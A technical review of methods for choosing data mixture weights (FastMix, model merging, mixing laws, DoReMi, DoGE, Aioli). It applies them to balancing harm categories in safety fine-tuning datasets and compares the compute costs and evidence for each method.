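Zhang and colleagues found that a mixture chosen for one model can partly carry over to a model from another family. They chose a mixture for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it still beat equal shares by 0.281 to 0.190 on their measure of improvement. This worked only when they reselected the examples within each domain for the Llama model. When they reused the examples ranked best for Qwen, the result was usually worse than not fine-tuning at all.

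### Cheaper substitutes for the swarm

Several methods still search for weights before the final run but avoid training dozens of proxy models. *FastMix* trains only one, drawing equally from every domain and multiplying each domain's loss by its weight. On average, this has the same effect as drawing from the domains in proportion to their weights. Because the weights are now part of the training objective, the method can adjust them by gradient descent, as it does the model's parameters.

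After a training step of size η, the effect of weight $w_i$ on the validation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_i$$

The two gradients on the right are those of the validation loss and the loss on domain i with respect to the model's parameters. Domain i's weight rises when they point in similar directions, because training on that domain then also reduces the validation loss, and falls when they point in opposite directions. The method alternates between updating the model and updating the domain weights, then uses the final domain weights to train the target model.

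| Search method | Pretraining: GPU-hours | Pretraining: average score | Fine-tuning: GPU-hours | Fine-tuning: average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FastMix | 1.3 | 48.2 | 2.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIMB | 71.9 | 47.5 | 117.4 | 59.9 |
| RegMix | 720.5 | 47.2 | 115.9 | below 59.9 |

CLIMB is a variant of the swarm method that narrows its search over several rounds. In the fine-tuning experiment, CLIMB and RegMix each used 64 proxies because the researchers didn't have enough compute to train hundreds at this size. The training data came from eight domains, including maths, code, dialogue and science. The search optimized for maths results, and the tests covered maths, code and science questions but not safety.

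Two features of *FastMix* make it harder to use for harm categories. First, it needs a target with a gradient, and an unsafe rate has none because it comes from a judge's verdicts on finished responses. *FastMix* reports that the search rarely converged when gradients were estimated for such measures. It recommends using the loss on good reference answers instead, but lower loss may not mean safer behaviour. Second, the method evaluates the effect of only one training step. If refusal is mostly a shared behaviour, a step on fraud examples and a step on self-harm examples will improve the validation loss by similar amounts, and the weights will hardly differ. Similar weights could be right, but they could also hide differences that only appear after longer training.

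Model merging replaces the swarm with one trained model per domain. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Merging Unlocks Simple and Scalable Multimodal Data Mixture Optimization*, fine-tuned an expert on each domain and averaged the experts' parameters using the mixture weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_n\theta_n$$

The merged model was then tested as a stand-in for one trained on that mixture. Once the experts are trained, trying another mixture requires only averaging them again to match it and testing the result.

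The approximation is reasonable because each domain's loss is shaped roughly like a bowl near that domain's expert. If all the bowls have the same shape, the lowest point of their weighted sum is exactly the weighted average of the experts. In practice the shapes differ, so the merged model is a rough guide, but it only has to rank the mixtures correctly.

Berasi and colleagues tried this on models that handle images and text, using mixtures of two to four domains, such as charts and text recognition, and testing on 14 benchmarks. The rank correlation between merged and trained models ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. For one of the two model families, a regression needed 15 or 16 training runs to rank mixtures as well as merging did with three or four. Merging ranked mixtures of 100,000 examples well when the experts were trained on 50,000 examples, but only weakly when they were trained on 10,000.

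Averaged over all benchmarks, the mixtures that Berasi and colleagues selected scored between 0.3 points lower and 0.5 points higher than equal weights. Better proxies could not have improved these results much, because the best mixture in any of their searches beat equal weights by only 0.7 points. The choice of mixture mattered more on individual benchmarks. On a counting task, one model scored 49.2 with equal weights on two domains and 58.4 with the mixture selected for that task.

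A safety developer may therefore find that weights hardly affect the average unsafe rate but change the rates for particular categories. The search would be more useful for lowering the worst category's rate. Zhang and colleagues mention scoring a mixture by its weakest task, which they consider suitable for safety-critical uses, though their own experiments use the average.

Merging would need adapting for harm categories, since an expert trained only on refusals might refuse everything. In the invented example, the developer could train eight experts, each on the same 36,000 general examples and 4,000 draws from one category. Any weighted average of the eight would then correspond to a mixture with 90% general data. This takes eight runs instead of 27. But the sabotage expert would see each of its 80 examples 50 times and would probably memorise them, whereas Berasi and colleagues' domains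 were large enough to fill the whole training budget without repeats.

MixMin, a 2025 method from Thudi and colleagues, also trains one small model per domain, but it averages their predictions instead of their parameters. It looks for the weights that minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$$

on text y from the target task, where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that domain i's model gives to the text. This function is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. Averaging predictions is accurate when the models are flexible enough to fit any mixture perfectly.

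The reasoning does not fully apply to fine-tuning, where the model learns responses to prompts. If every prompt clearly belonged to one category, a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would recognise the category and respond as that category's expert would, for any nonzero weights. Category weights matter because data and training are limited, the model has to generalise to unfamiliar prompts, and some prompts lie between categories. A method that assumes perfect learning leaves out most of these factors.

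### A learned mixture against equal shares

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* contains the most useful comparison with uniform weights, because its conditions are close to those of a small safety dataset. Zhang and colleagues chose small subsets from a pool of 50,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The pool covered eight skill domains, including maths, code, dialogue and creative writing, but not safety. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

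The method first fits a predictor to trial runs and uses it to choose how many examples to take from each domain. It then picks the most valuable examples within each domain. The uniform baseline takes the same number from every domain and ranks examples the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weights. The score is the reduction in held-out loss, averaged over the domains. Most results are averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, but the result for the learned mixture at 1,000 examples is averaged over ten.

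| Examples selected | Learned mixture minus uniform | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | −0.065 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | +0.028 | 0.0013 |
| 2,500 | −0.007 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | +0.027 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | +0.029 | 0.31 |

With 1,000 examples, the learned mixture scored 0.694 and uniform weights scored 0.666. This improvement of about 4% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 examples, the learned mixture was clearly worse. The results for larger subsets are uncertain, and the paper reports a p-value for 5,000 examples of 0.41 in one table and 0.008 in another.

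Zhang and colleagues think that 500 examples are too few for the domains to help one another once the method divides the examples among them. Pham and colleagues' safety experiment is consistent with this, since equal sampling beat random sampling by the widest margin when they had only 150 safety examples. A developer with a few hundred safety examples is probably better off weighting the harm categories equally than searching for weights.

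The same paper tested on this data older mixture methods that had worked well in pretraining. RegMix scored 0.657, DoReMi 0.627, and DIDS, which changes the weights during training, 0.634, all below the 0.666 of uniform weights. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues say only that the choice of examples within domains was fixed for RegMix and DoReMi, and that choice may have differed from the one used with uniform weights.

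The learned mixture's advantage also grew with LoRA rank, which determines how many parameters fine-tuning adds to the model. At rank 8, the advantage was 0.008 and could have been due to chance. It rose to 0.028 at rank 16 and 0.046 at rank 32. If the same is true of safety data, a developer who searches at a low rank to save money may see no benefit from a mixture that would help at a higher rank.

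Some of the results suggest that the method tolerates imperfect categories. The optimized weights still beat uniform weights by 3.5% when the eight domains were merged into four, and by 3.2% when automatically formed clusters replaced the domains. When the researchers gave 20% of the examples wrong labels, the average score on four benchmarks fell by only 0.7%. These labels were wrong at random, though, and a labelling model that keeps confusing the same harm categories could reduce performance more.

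Finding the mixture took 16 GPU-hours, while five training runs on 1,000 examples took 0.58. Uniform weights with 5,000 examples scored 0.678 and took 2.92 GPU-hours in total, so adding data achieved part of the improvement with much less compute. For rare harms, the extra examples may not be available. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting a small pilot predictor and using the learned mixture only if its predicted gain over uniform weights is larger than the uncertainty, though they have not tested this rule separately.

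### The target model as its own proxy

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by running the whole search on the target model. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 0.117 GPU-hours per thousand examples for Qwen3-8B. At that rate, one run on the 40,000 examples in the invented dataset would take about 4.7 GPU-hours, and the 27 runs for eight categories would take about 126. This is probably an overestimate, because their full-data runs went through the examples three times. *FastMix* reports a similar total for 64 smaller proxies, and anyone who can fine-tune such a model could easily supply that much compute. The 99 runs for the *AgentDoG* labels would take about 460 GPU-hours, and the 3,363 runs for combinations of those labels would take nearly 16,000.

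Every model in such a swarm is also a finished candidate, so if the regression fits badly, the developer can still use the best of the 27. The swarm should include the proportional and uniform mixtures so that the baselines go through the same training and tests. The developer could also let the general share vary instead of fixing it at 90%. This adds one domain, for 30 runs in total, and lets the search adjust the balance between safety and general data, which may matter more than the split between categories.

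Testing adds to the cost, since testing 27 runs on 800 prompts each produces 21,600 responses for a judge to read, before any repeats to reduce noise. This is affordable for a model that gives short answers, but agent tests can involve long sequences of actions in a simulated environment and may cost more than the training.

Shortening the runs would save money, but a short run is also a proxy, and it may rank mixtures differently from the full run. In the merging experiments, experts trained on a tenth of the data ranked mixtures poorly. Cutting the general data from 36,000 examples to 5,000 while keeping all 4,000 safety examples would also raise the proportion of safety data, which could make every mixture look safer and more prone to over-refusal than it would be in the full run. A better way to save money is to use LoRA for the search, at a rank high enough for the mixture to matter,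 and to fully fine-tune only on the few best mixtures.

The case for small proxies is stronger when the target has hundreds of billions of parameters, or when safety training uses reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate its own responses throughout. A developer could then use a smaller model from the same family, which is likely to share much of the target's pretraining data. Before relying on it, the developer could train both models on five or six very different mixtures and check whether the mixtures rank in roughly the same order for each. *RegMix* and *Olmix* made this check for pretraining with far more mixtures. Nobody appears to have published one for harm categories, so a developer would have to complete those few large runs before knowing whether the small ones are useful.

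## Mixing laws that predict the result from the weights

A mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the mixture weights of its training data. As in RegMix, the developer fits it to the results of a swarm of training runs. RegMix's decision trees can fit a relationship of almost any shape, whereas a mixing law fixes the shape in advance. A mixing law therefore usually needs fewer runs, and its constants have meanings the developer can check, but extra runs will not correct the shape if it is wrong.

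Most mixing laws were developed for pretraining. The main exception, a law for supervised fine-tuning, was tested with safety as a single domain rather than as separate harm categories.

### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this formula for the loss on held-out text from domain i:

$$L_i(w) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, w_j\Big)$$

The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and $k_i$ scales the rest. Each $t_{ij}$ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. A negative value means the loss on domain i falls as the weight of domain j rises.

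Suppose that in the law for privacy, t is −2 for privacy examples, −0.6 for fraud examples and 0 for sabotage examples. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from sabotage to privacy multiplies the removable part of the privacy loss by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. Moving them to fraud instead multiplies it by $e^{-0.06}$, or 0.94. The formula is attractive here because it can represent this kind of overlap between harm categories.

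With eight categories, each law has ten constants: c, k and eight values of t. Eight laws therefore have 80 constants. Because the weights sum to one, adding the same number to every t and reducing k to match leaves the predictions unchanged, so each law has only nine free constants. The 27 runs that *Olmix* recommends for eight domains would give three measurements per free constant.

Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, fitted the law to 24 of them and predicted the results for the other eight. The predictions missed by an average of 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have missed by 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. They then combined the law with formulas for model size and training length to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters. After 100 billion tokens, this model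 matched one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

Other researchers have had less success with the law. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used several methods to choose mixtures for a 774-million-parameter model and trained it on 3 billion tokens of each. The exponential law's mixture gave a test perplexity of 23.3, while uniform weights gave 21.7 with 30% more tokens. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) found better mixtures with a different formula than with the exponential law in all four of its settings. Both papers presented their own methods, so they may not have used the best set-up for the exponential law.

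The law also applies to only one model size and one amount of training data. A law fitted to runs with 4,000 safety examples does not predict the results with 8,000. This is a serious limitation in safety fine-tuning, because Pham and colleagues found that the number of safety examples mattered much more than the split between categories.

### A law for supervised fine-tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, built a law that uses amounts of data instead of shares:

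$$L_i = C_i\,\big(N_i + k_i (N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the amount of data from domain $i$ and $N$ is the total. $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, $C_i$ sets the size of the rest of the loss, and $\beta_i$ determines how quickly that part falls as data is added.

The term $k_i (N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$, the transferred data, is the amount of data from domain i that would lower the loss as much as all the other data does. For example, if 3,300 examples from other categories lower the privacy loss as much as 200 privacy examples would, the transferred data is 200, and a set with 700 privacy examples counts as having 900. The term also keeps the predicted loss finite for a domain with no data of its own. Ye and colleagues had rejected power laws because these laws predict an infinite loss at a weight of zero.

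The law has five constants per domain, or 40 for eight categories, half as many as the exponential law. It needs fewer because it treats all data from outside a domain alike. In the invented dataset, the other data for privacy consists of 3,300 safety examples and 36,000 general ones, and the law assumes that a fraud example and a cookery question help equally with privacy. This is a poor assumption when harm categories overlap.

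To fit the constants, Li and colleagues first train a model on equal amounts of data from every domain. They then change the amount of data from one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times the original, leaving the others unchanged. This takes 1 + 4K runs for K domains, so the three domains in their main experiment need 13 runs and eight harm categories would need 33. Counting the general data as a ninth domain raises the total to 37.

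Each domain's constants come from five runs: the original and the four in which that domain's amount changed. The method then looks for the weights that minimize the sum of the predicted losses. This sum is convex when every β is positive and every α is between 0 and 1.

Rare categories limit the size of the trial runs. With only 80 sabotage examples, the developer can triple the sabotage data without repeats only if the original run has at most 26 examples per category. A run with 26 per category would have 208 safety examples, about a twentieth of the 4,000 in the final dataset.

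### One loss by hand

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on instruction following, maths and code, with 660,000 tokens from each in the original run. For instruction following, the fitted constants were C = 1.1562, k = 0.1948, α = 0.5288, β = 0.0510 and E = 1.0967.

Let one unit be 660,000 tokens. The original run then has one unit of instruction data and two units of other data, and the calculation is:

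1. Transferred data: 0.1948 × 2^0.5288 = 0.281 units.
2. Effective data: 1 + 0.281 = 1.281 units.
3. Predicted loss: 1.1562 × 1.281^(−0.0510) + 1.0967 = 2.238.

Doubling the instruction data raises the effective data to 2.281 units and lowers the prediction to 2.205. A developer would need quite precise measurements to detect a 1.5% change.

The paper defines N as a number of tokens, so the choice of unit needs checking. If N is in tokens, the transferred data is 0.1948 × 1,320,000^0.5288, which makes 1.32 million tokens of maths and code equivalent to only about 340 tokens of instruction data. If N is in units of 660,000 tokens, they would be equivalent to about 185,000 tokens. The table compares the two readings for the original run, which all three laws share. The last column gives the same model's perplexities after training on 5 million tokens.

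| Domain | Prediction with N in tokens | Prediction with N in units of 660,000 | Measured perplexity at 5 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 1.68 | 2.24 | 3.73 |
| Maths | 1.92 | 2.24 | 1.63 |
| Code | 1.81 | 2.24 | 2.18 |

If N is in tokens, the laws imply that maths is the hardest domain and instruction following the easiest, the reverse of what Li and colleagues measured. With N in units of 660,000 tokens, the three laws agree almost exactly. This agreement would be expected if each law had been fitted to the overall perplexity of the same run, but surprising if the laws described three different domains. The paper's plot of the fitted curves also shows overall perplexity. The constants therefore seem to use units of 660,000 tokens and to describe how each domain's data changes overall perplexity.

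The fitted floor for maths also supports this interpretation. It is 1.4934, but the model reached a maths perplexity of 1.464 after training on 200 million tokens, and a real floor could not be higher than a measured result.

A developer who copies the procedure should fit each category's law to that category's own loss. A law fitted to the overall loss shows which examples improve the average, but it can't show whether the model still handles self-harm badly. The paper includes a proof, under the heading "No Domains Left Behind", that no domain gets zero weight while it offers a larger marginal improvement than domains with positive weight. Even with separate losses, this result does not guarantee good performance in every category, because a category with a high loss that falls slowly can still receive little data.

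### What five runs can determine

In the five runs for instruction following, the amount of other data is always two units, so the transferred data is a constant, 0.281. Any pair of k and α that produces this number fits the runs equally well, but these pairs give very different predictions for larger datasets. The table shows three such pairs, including the two ends of the allowed range for α.

| α | k that fits the five runs | Transfer from 132 million tokens of other data |
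|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.281 | 0.19 million tokens |
| 0.5288 (published) | 0.1948 | 2.1 million tokens |
| 1 | 0.1405 | 18.5 million tokens |

The difference matters most for a rare category such as sabotage, because transfer from other data could outweigh the category's few examples. If α is close to 1, the model may learn most of what it needs to know about sabotage from a large safety dataset. If α is close to 0, it has to learn nearly all of this from the sabotage examples.

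The floor is also uncertain. With β near 0.05, the curve is almost a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data, and the runs cover only a ninefold range. They determine the height and slope of that line fairly well but give little information about where it would level off. Four quantities (C, β, E and the fixed transfer) remain to be fitted to five measurements, so a close fit is weak evidence that the law is right.

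A developer can improve the fit without extra training by using all 33 runs for every category. Tripling the fraud data, for example, also changes the amount of non-privacy data, which helps to separate k from α when fitting privacy. But with eight categories, the amount of other data would range only from 6.3 to 9 units, so it would be worth adding a few runs that halve or double all the categories together.

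### Distance from the best mixture

Li and colleagues compared their mixtures with a grid search over instruction following, maths and code. The grid had 21 mixtures, with weights in steps of one eighth and at least one eighth for each domain. They tested four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with three data budgets. Their mixtures' overall perplexity was on average 0.66% higher than the best grid mixture's, though it was slightly lower in two of the 12 cases.

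The same grid would be useless for eight harm categories, since giving each category at least one eighth leaves only uniform weights. Allowing zeros would produce 6,435 mixtures, so a method that comes within 1% after 33 runs would save a lot of work.

However, the gap grew with the budget. Averaged over the four models, it was 0.27% at 5 million tokens, 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million. This is a fourfold increase, although Li and colleagues say that the gap does not expand significantly. We would expect such growth if small trial runs didn't determine how the law behaves at larger scales. The comparison also includes only the best grid mixture, so a developer can't use it to work out how much the method gains over equal weights.

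### Safety as one of six domains

In the test closest to safety fine-tuning, Li and colleagues reweighted Tulu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data. They divided it into general conversation, knowledge recall, maths, code, precise instruction following and safety. They kept the total amount of data fixed and compared the learned weights with the original ones and with weights that gave every domain either the same number of tokens or the same number of examples.

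For Llama-3.1-70B, the learned mixture raised safety data from 4.65% to 25.25% of the tokens and cut maths data from 57.77% to 12.81%. With equal numbers of examples from each domain, safety data made up 6.04% of the tokens.

| Model and measure | Original | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Learned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety perplexity | 2.355 | 2.670 | 3.171 | 2.235 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, safety perplexity | 2.214 | 2.312 | 2.380 | 2.231 |
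| Qwen2.5-32B, safety perplexity | 2.433 | 2.546 | 2.491 | 2.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety score | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, safety score | 47.4 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety score | 53.5 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 56.1 |

The learned mixture improved the safety score of all three models compared with the original weights. The score is the average of ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. Neither test measures whether a model refuses to help with fraud or wrongly declines a harmless question about it, so we cannot infer the 70-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate in any harm category from its 5.3-point gain.

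The larger safety share may not explain the gain either, since the other five weights also changed. With equal examples, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 51.8, only 0.9 points below its score with the learned mixture, which had four times as many safety tokens. The learned mixture also slightly raised this model's safety perplexity, even though the mixture's safety share was more than five times the original.

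The perplexities for general conversation provide a test of the law. This domain had 16.42% of the tokens in the original mixture and 16.67% under equal tokens. Since $N_i$ is nearly the same in both mixtures and N is the same, the law predicts nearly the same loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the perplexity was 3.589 with the original weights and 4.955 with equal tokens. The larger Llama model and the Qwen model showed smaller differences in the same direction. The kinds of other data in the mixture probably affect the loss, contrary to the law's assumption, though repeated examples from the smaller domains may also have contributed to the differences.

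Averaged over all six tests, the learned mixture came first for both Llama models, by 0.3 and 0.2 points, and second for Qwen. On the instruction-following test, both Llama models did worse with it than with the original weights. These results support tuning the share of safety data, but they provide no evidence about how to divide that share among harm categories.

### Weights that change with scale

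The best mixture can change as a dataset grows, because a model learns most of what it can from some domains with little data, while other domains remain useful for longer. Kang and colleagues studied this in pretraining with a simpler law, which Li and colleagues later drew on for their trial runs. Kang's law treats the contribution from other domains as fixed. Fitting it involves increasing each domain's amount of data once and decreasing it once, which takes 2K + 1 runs for K domains, or 17 for eight categories.

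They chose weights for two budgets and tested both sets of weights at each. The table gives the test perplexities.

| Weights | Trained on 0.3 billion tokens | Trained on 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Chosen at 0.3 billion tokens | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Chosen at 1.2 billion tokens | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each learned mixture did best at the scale at which it was learned, but the weights chosen at 0.3 billion tokens still achieved about 90% of the possible gain at 1.2 billion.

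For larger differences, *AutoScale* extrapolates from the best mixtures at two small budgets. If each domain's loss follows its own power law, every domain's amount grows by a constant factor from one budget to the next. For example, if the best split is 100 fraud and 50 sabotage examples at the first budget, and 150 and 100 at the second, fraud grows by a factor of 1.5 and sabotage by a factor of 2. The next two splits are then 225 and 200, and about 338 and 400. Fraud's share falls from 67% to 46% over the four budgets. Li and colleagues warn that this procedure can amplify small differences into extreme weights. An error in either of the first two splits would have the same effect, because each step multiplies it again.

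The optimal weights under Li and colleagues' own law change more slowly with the budget. Solving the law with the constants for Llama 3.2-3B, in units of 660,000 tokens, gives 41% instruction following, 27% maths and 32% code for 5 million tokens, and 42%, 25% and 33% for 200 million. Their grid search also found that the best mixture depended on the budget, but the small changes under the law suggest that a developer need not refit it every time the dataset grows a little. The extrapolation is weaker for a tenfold increase because of the problem with k and α.

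Model size can affect the best mixture too. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) predicts loss from the model's size, the number of tokens and the weights. The simplest laws of this kind add separate terms for size and mixture. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumes mixtures rank in the same order at every scale. Such a law therefore cannot be used to detect when the best mixture for a small proxy is wrong for a large model.

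Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, removed this assumption. Their law, CAMEL, treats a model's size M as a capacity that training divides among hidden domains:

$$L(w, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\eta_i^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \eta_i = \sum_j t_{ij} w_j$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the share of hidden domain i in dataset j, and $\eta_i$ is the total weight that hidden domain i receives from all datasets. This resembles the exposure formula for overlapping harm categories, except that CAMEL estimates the overlaps from the training runs instead of taking them from labels. Since model size and mixture appear in the same term, the best weights can differ for a larger model.

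Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token. They then used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters and 1.2 billion active ones. The search used half as much compute as earlier methods, and the mixture improved benchmark performance by up to 3%. For a fixed amount of compute, predictions were most accurate when they concentrated the trial runs on the smallest and largest models. A developer using proxies for safety fine-tuning could similarly do most runs on a small model and a few on the largest one that the budget allows.

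The experiments were on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and did not involve safety. The formula's derivation also assumes that each hidden domain's weight varies only slightly between mixtures. Moving from proportional to uniform weights in the invented dataset multiplies sabotage's weight by more than six, so the formula may not apply to the mixtures a safety developer most wants to compare.

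### Interactions between domains

Smooth formulas have failed in one fine-tuning setting that resembles agent safety. *DaMo* (2025) tried to predict the task scores of models that operate mobile phones from their training mixture. Exponential and power-law functions did not fit how the scores changed during training, even with one or two datasets, so the method uses a neural network as its predictor. A network can fit less regular behaviour, but it lacks a law's readable constants and the fixed shape that lets a law be fitted from few training runs.

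Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, plans to keep a formula and add interactions between domains. The method has two stages, and Zhang has tested only the first. It records each domain's loss during an ordinary fine-tuning run and fits a curve:

$$L_i(D) = a_i D^{-\alpha_i} + b_i$$

where D is the number of training steps. Domains then get more weight if their loss levels off at a high value, falls slowly or still has room to improve. This needs no swarm, which would suit a developer with little compute.

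Zhang tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with eight domains, one of them safety. The new mixture raised a coding score from 23.2 to 27.0 and a tool-use score from 54.5 to 58.1. None of the tests measured safety, and the published fits cover only five domains, which don't include safety. Those fits were poor, explaining between 18% and 64% of the variation in loss. For four of the five, the fitted $a_i$ was below $2 \times 10^{-11}$, which, taken at face value, makes the curve flat. $\alpha_i$ then has no visible effect on the predicted loss, even though it helps determine the new weights. The benchmark gains may be real, but the fitted curves do not convincingly explain them.

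The planned second stage would change each weight by up to 20% around the new mixture and fit the effect of every domain and every pair of domains. This could detect, for example, that fraud examples help with privacy only when the dataset already contains some privacy examples. It would also need far more runs than the exponential law. With eight domains and weights that sum to one, each domain's formula has 36 constants: the starting loss, seven separate effects, and 28 effects of squares and pairs. The developer would therefore need at least 36 runs to fit the formula and additional runs to check the fit.

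## Changing the weights during training

Fitting a mixing law to eight harm categories takes dozens of training runs. Online reweighting usually takes only a few, because it adjusts the mixture weights during a run, using signals from that run. Some methods do this on a proxy model, then use the average mixture weights to train the target model. Others adjust the weights while training the target model.

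### Excess loss in DoReMi

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) looked for pretraining weights that would work well on every domain, without choosing test tasks in advance. They used excess loss, which is the model's loss on a domain minus a reference model's loss on the same text. Loss alone is a poor signal because some text stays hard to predict however much of it a model has trained on.

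A high excess loss means that the reference model predicts the text well and the current model does not, so the current model can still learn from it. According to the post *DoReMi* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2023), a low excess loss may mean that the text is too noisy to learn or that the current model has already learned it.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as the proportional weights.
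2. Start training a proxy model of the same size. Begin with equal weights, and draw each batch equally from all domains.
3. For each batch, calculate the average excess loss per token in every domain, counting negative values as zero.
4. Raise the weights of domains with a high excess loss, using the formula below.
5. Take a training step in which each domain's loss counts in proportion to its new weight, then return to step 3 with the next batch.
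6. At the end, average the weights over all steps, and train the target model on data sampled with these average weights.

If domain i has weight $w_i$ and excess loss $\lambda_i$, the update in step 4 is

$$w_i' = w_i\, e^{\eta\lambda_i}, \qquad w_i^{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,\frac{w_i'}{\sum_j w_j'} + \frac{c}{n}$$

where η is the step size and n the number of domains. The last term is smoothing, which mixes in a small share c of uniform weights so that no domain disappears. Xie and colleagues set η to 1 and c to 0.001.

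Suppose the eight harm categories start with equal weights, and the excess loss is 0.5 for sabotage and 0.1 for each of the others. One update raises the weight of sabotage from 12.5% to 17.6%. If the excess losses stayed the same, ten updates would bring it close to 90%. The method depends on the excess losses changing in response to the weights. Normally, the extra weight speeds up learning on sabotage, its excess loss falls, and other categories gain weight again.

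At every step, the weights move towards the domain with the largest excess loss, while training reduces the loss there. This is a minimax problem, in which training minimizes the largest excess loss. This objective suits safety work, where a developer may care more about the worst harm category than about the average.

Xie and colleagues ran the search with 280-million-parameter models on the 22 domains of the Pile, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters. The search took 8% of the compute of the final run. Compared with the Pile's default weights, the new weights raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the model reached the accuracy of the default weights 2.6 times faster. Perplexity fell in all 22 domains, although 13 of them had lower weights than before. One possible explanation is that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, so more of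 the training data can be text that helps across domains.

The share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.36%, while that of a general web crawl rose from 11.2% to 60.6%. In the invented dataset, a harm category with a 0.36% share of the 4,000 safety draws would get about 14 examples. That may be enough for a harm the model already refuses to help with, but probably not for one it fails to recognise.

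The weights also depend on the details of the search. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, a different collection of web text gained the most. Since the two collections are similar, perhaps only their combined weight mattered, as can happen with overlapping harm categories. *DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) reports that DoReMi's weights oscillated greatly during training. On seven domains, the weights from a 10,000-step run and a 50,000-step run differed by 0.08 on average, which is large given that the average weight is 0.14.

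### Effects between domains

DoReMi scores each domain by its own excess loss, so it ignores what fraud examples teach a model about privacy. Fan and colleagues' method, DoGE, takes such effects into account and needs no reference model. At each step of a proxy's training, it gives domain j the score

$$a_j = \nabla L_j \cdot \sum_i \nabla L_i$$

and raises the weights of domains with high scores. As in *FastMix*, the score is high when the gradients point in similar directions. It is also high when domain j's own gradient is large, which suggests that the model still has much to learn there. On seven pretraining domains, Fan and colleagues improved average accuracy by 1.7 points over uniform weights.

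A variant of DoGE optimizes for a target domain that is absent from the training data. A developer could keep all 80 sabotage examples out of training and use them as the target. The weights would then favour the categories that most improve the model's performance on those examples. This would make use of examples that are too few to train on, though nobody appears to have tried it.

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several mixture methods with uniform weights, using 160-million-parameter models and six combinations of pretraining domains. One of the methods, Skill-It, first trains a model on each domain alone to measure how the domains affect one another. The table's third column gives the change in average perplexity (negative is better) for the largest combination, which had seven domains and a perplexity of 26.43 under uniform weights.

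| Method | Combinations where it beat uniform weights | Change with seven domains | Extra training runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Exponential mixing law | 4 of 6 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.18 | One per domain |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +0.70 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +0.95 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.24 | 0 |

No earlier method consistently beat uniform weights, and DoReMi was as much as 6.9 perplexity points worse. DoReMi also did worse than uniform weights in Zhang, Wang and Li's comparison on small instruction datasets, so the problem extends beyond pretraining.

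To find the cause, Chen and colleagues wrote the online methods in a common form:

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i^{\text{now}} - \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the amount by which training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. This formula explained about 95% of the variation in loss when fitted to real training runs, so its form was adequate, but the methods estimated $A_{ij}$ inaccurately. Methods whose estimates were closer to the fitted values tended to improve more on uniform weights, and this relationship explained about half of the variation in the results.

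DoReMi in effect sets every $A_{ij}$ between different domains to zero. This is an especially poor assumption for harm categories, because refusal learned in one category carries over to others.

Aioli estimates the effects directly. For part of each training round, it trains the model in short intervals, each on a mixture made up mostly of one domain. After each interval it measures the change in held-out loss on every domain, and uses these changes to solve for $A_{ij}$. It then updates the weights for the rest of the round. It can also start from weights found on shorter runs, and adjusting them improved the result in 28 of 30 cases.

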